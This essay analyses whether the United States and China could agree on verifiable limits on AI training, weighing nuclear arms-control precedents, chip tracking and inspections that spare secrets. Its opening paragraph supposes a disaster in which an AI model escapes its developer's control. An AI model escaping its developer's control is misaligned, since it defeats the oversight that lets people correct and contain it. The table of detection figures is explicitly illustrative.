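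The effect of a disaster would probably depend on whom people blamed. Baker and colleagues cite the international response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a case of rapid cooperation, but the attackers were terrorists whom Washington, Moscow and Beijing could all oppose. A terrorist attack using AI might have a similar effect. If a model escaped its developer's control, rival governments could each imagine the same thing happening at home. An attack by a rival's intelligence service, like the hacking campaign that Dodge and Hochberg describe, would do more to justify racing.

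### Whether a lead would last

Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China keep developing AI but warn each other of large training runs. He argues that even this makes sense only if neither government expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the first country to reach some level of AI could keep everyone else from catching up, a warning would give its rival time to respond. The leading country would therefore have no reason to join, though the one behind would welcome the warnings. Some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A race for a durable monopoly might not offer that basis, and inspection technology could not supply it.

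Dodge and Hochberg think the United States is in roughly this position. They argue that China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if others slow down while it speeds up. Chinese state media made the opposite objection to Amodei's proposal, saying that slowing down would preserve the American lead. Either could be right, depending on whether an agreement lets the follower catch up first, so limits do not always favour whoever is behind.

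Their essay also gives evidence that the lead may not last. They cite estimates that American and allied control over chips and chip-making tools has a half-life of five to ten years. If it is five years, only a quarter of the advantage would remain after ten. They also believe the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its cheap and widely used R1 model on the outputs of Western models, which suggests that a lead in models is hard to keep. A government whose advantage is shrinking has a reason to bargain while it still has something to offer.

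That reply fails if AI could deliver a decisive advantage within those ten years. Nobody knows whether it could, and the uncertainty may help negotiators. A president certain of winning would refuse a deal, but one who thought she might lose a race for a permanent monopoly might prefer to stop the race. The same fear could lead her to race harder, though, if she thought her rival would secretly carry on.

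### Counting a general-purpose technology

Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. They point out that one model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day without any change in inventory that an inspector could see. They say the AI model Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument, working from a conversation with one of them. Claude's authorship is no reason to dismiss the argument, and human critics have made similar points.

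Nuclear technology also has overlapping military and civilian uses, which Baker counts as a similarity to AI. The comparison does not fully answer the objection, because AI is spreading through far more of the economy than uranium enrichment has. Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests that this wider spread makes inspections more likely to expose secrets the agreement does not cover.

A better answer is that an agreement need not regulate every use of AI. The limits Scher and colleagues propose apply only to larger training runs, and Baker and colleagues also consider only large-scale computing. Under either approach, a lawyer could keep using a finished model without any inspector needing to know what she asked it.

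Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips, because they want strict export controls on hardware, on computing rented through the cloud and on chips already in circulation. If Washington could track chips well enough to keep them from China, it could also count them for a treaty. They admit that some chips get past the present controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over an alleged scheme to disguise where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Such evasion would be a problem for a treaty too, although treaty inspectors would have access that customs officers lack.

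The general-purpose objection is stronger against the choice of what to count. Baker and colleagues accept that limiting the size of training runs may not prevent the harmful abilities that governments worry about. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power to answer a question, without a new training run. He defends training runs as a target only in the near term. His reasons are that large runs need so many chips and so much power that they are fairly visible, and that they can leave evidence before the model is finished.

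### Inspection that spares secrets

The main new argument about inspection is Daley's claim that familiar verification problems make each other worse for AI. He imagines a treaty that bars the United States and China from carrying out any training run above a certain size unless it is declared in advance and monitored. To check compliance, a monitor might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work and how its best laboratory organises its research.

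AI can extract more from whatever data the monitoring government receives. Harmless-looking totals, combined with satellite photographs, job advertisements and published papers, may reveal when a laboratory trains its models. Better AI might find even more in the stored data years later, so the inspected government assumes the worst and shares less. With less data, the monitoring government becomes less sure that its rival is complying and asks for more access. Opponents at home cite the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying.

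Coe and Vaynman's model shows how better monitoring could leave the two sides no closer to a deal. In the earlier example, Arvia needed at least a 36% chance of detecting a failed attempt to cheat, and no deal could survive if inspection made a conflict worth more than about 7.5 to Arvia. Suppose the agreement now covers training runs, and Belmar supplies power readings from its data centres. The figures for each kind of monitoring are invented.

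| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Value of a conflict to Arvia | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily readings, today's analysis | 30% | 7.2 | No, too little detection |
| Daily readings, better AI analysis | 45% | 7.8 | No, too much exposed |
| Weekly readings, better AI analysis | 33% | 7.4 | No, too little detection |
| Daily readings, sealed device that reports only violations | 45% | 7.3 | Yes |

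In the third row, Belmar has responded to the better analysis by supplying less data. If Arvia's legislators then insisted on a 50% chance of detection, they would need more data than the daily readings Belmar had just withdrawn. But if better analysis improved detection much more than it improved spying, some intermediate amount of data could satisfy both governments. Daley shows only that stronger monitoring can make agreement harder.

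The last row illustrates the remedy Daley calls "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, so that neither government has to rely on inspectors to ignore the rest. The inspected government should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much other information leaked when a monitor asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data.

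Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty used an instrument that measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the similar SS-25 without taking a missile apart. They argue that experts could check that measurement against objective standards, but no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will be harmful. This difference matters most for agreements about how a model behaves. Checking how much computing a data centre did is closer to the nuclear case.

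Daley says it is conjecture whether filterability can work against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but that is far from protecting a whole agreement. No device can stop a government from combining the permitted data with what its spies learn. Daley expects his remedies to slow the cycle but does not claim they would end it.

Another difficulty is that private companies hold most of the secrets in AI. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that governments, by contrast, led the development of nuclear weapons. Baker replies that many privately owned nuclear plants already accept inspection. He also cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case since 1970 of the agency disclosing confidential safeguards information. That record is encouraging, but a stolen AI model would be worth more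 than most of what an inspector could learn at a power station, and a thief could copy it in full.

Private ownership also affects how leaders form their beliefs. Kennedy could ask government scientists whether a ban was safe. A president who wants to know how dangerous the newest AI is has to rely heavily on competing companies that profit from it, so their warnings are easy to dismiss as marketing. The independent evaluators in Amodei's proposal could help if they reported to governments and not only to the companies that gave them access.

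### Overruling opponents

Trump and Xi look well placed to make a concession. Trump's record of opposing regulation might protect him from accusations of weakness, as Mattes and Weeks's experiments on hawks suggest, and Xi faces no election. The heads of three leading American developers have also endorsed a slower pace, which gives a president support from industry that Kennedy did not have from his weapons designers.

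These allies may not support an actual treaty. The developers want China restrained as well, and executives who support a slowdown in general could still oppose inspectors in their own data centres. According to Baker and colleagues, technology lobbyists helped turn Congress away from stricter AI rules by arguing that the rules would hand the American lead to China. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group proposes a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, admitted that his audience was "probably not going to listen".

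Even a willing leader has to work through officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that bureaucratic capacity may limit the US–China dialogue sooner than mistrust does, because so many agencies have overlapping responsibilities for AI. An agency that distrusts China can also obstruct an agreement by asking for another safeguard instead of opposing it openly.

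Daley expects opponents to do the same with technical standards. They could ask how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and how to count a run spread over several companies. Some of these questions would expose real defects and others would be attempts to kill the agreement, as Gallagher found in the test ban debate. Daley proposes agreeing on the tests in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A panel with security clearances could keep secret any details that would help someone cheat. These arrangements would make it harder for opponents to invent a new doubt each time a deal came close, but only if both governments trusted the panel.

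### Whether China would reciprocate

Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would sign an agreement and cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet record during the Cold War.

If they are right about Chinese intentions, the United States should insist on strong verification, and the nuclear record gives some reason to think it can work. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system used to verify each of three kinds of treaty: nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. He also found few known attempts to cheat, so these systems have rarely been tested. Weaker inspections of declared sites missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya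 and Syria.

Detecting violations would not be enough if nobody acted on them. Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to cheating, from reciprocal violations to sanctions and military attack. Each would also hurt the government that used it, so a cheater might doubt that other governments would follow through.

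Chinese statements leave some room for reciprocity. The China Daily editorial that attacked Amodei also said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". But restraint in AI is hard for a rival to see. Gorbachev could blow up missiles in front of inspectors, whereas a laboratory that decides not to train a model gives inspectors nothing to examine. A government might hold back and get no credit for it, as Iraq did when it destroyed its weapons in secret.

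An exchange of American chips for inspections in China is easier to imagine. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some blanket bans with narrower controls. China would get chips it wants, American companies would get sales, and inspectors would gain experience while the stakes were limited. Washington restricts Chinese access to high-end chips but already licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA. But if China later expelled the inspectors, Washington could not easily recover the chips already sold.

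### Groundwork and the speed of change

Baker's optimism in 2023 depended on preparation. He proposed building verification into AI chips, such as a tamper-evident record of their activity, and having inspectors confirm that the chips were in place and intact. He roughly estimated that these inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear plants, or less. Researchers would first have to develop methods that protected secrets at an acceptable price. Governments would also need to set up a limited system they could expand. IAEA inspections expanded this way, from research reactors to all declared nuclear plants and then to searches for undeclared ones.

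He has since become more cautious about chips. The 2025 report he wrote with colleagues describes "severe security challenges" in relying on features built into them and adds five other layers of verification. It also gives verification a more temporary purpose. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given level of AI out of reach indefinitely, because chips and training methods will improve. Inspectors would monitor the most advanced systems to give governments time to prepare defences before others could build the same thing. Together, these changes narrow his earlier argument without abandoning it.

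The technology for verifying AI rules is not ready yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of hardware governance mechanisms. Chip space is not the obstacle, since one design in the survey would take up less than 1% of the area of an advanced Nvidia chip. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, and judges that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, takes nuclear verification as proof that such an effort works. IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to start preparing verification methods now.

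Treaties may still be too slow. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI could change greatly during a single negotiation. Suppose better methods each year halve the computing needed to train a given model, and talks last six years, as the INF negotiations did. A limit of 10²⁴ operations proposed at the start would by the end allow models that would have needed 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations when talks began, 64 times the limit.

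Negotiators can design a treaty to be easy to update. Baker found that the IAEA adopted new inspection technology quickly when a majority vote was enough, while changes that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. He blames the agency's early failure to find secret plants partly on agreements that were too hard to update. An AI treaty could let a joint body lower the computing limit each year as methods improved. But each government would then be agreeing in advance to limits it had not seen and that its rival would help set.
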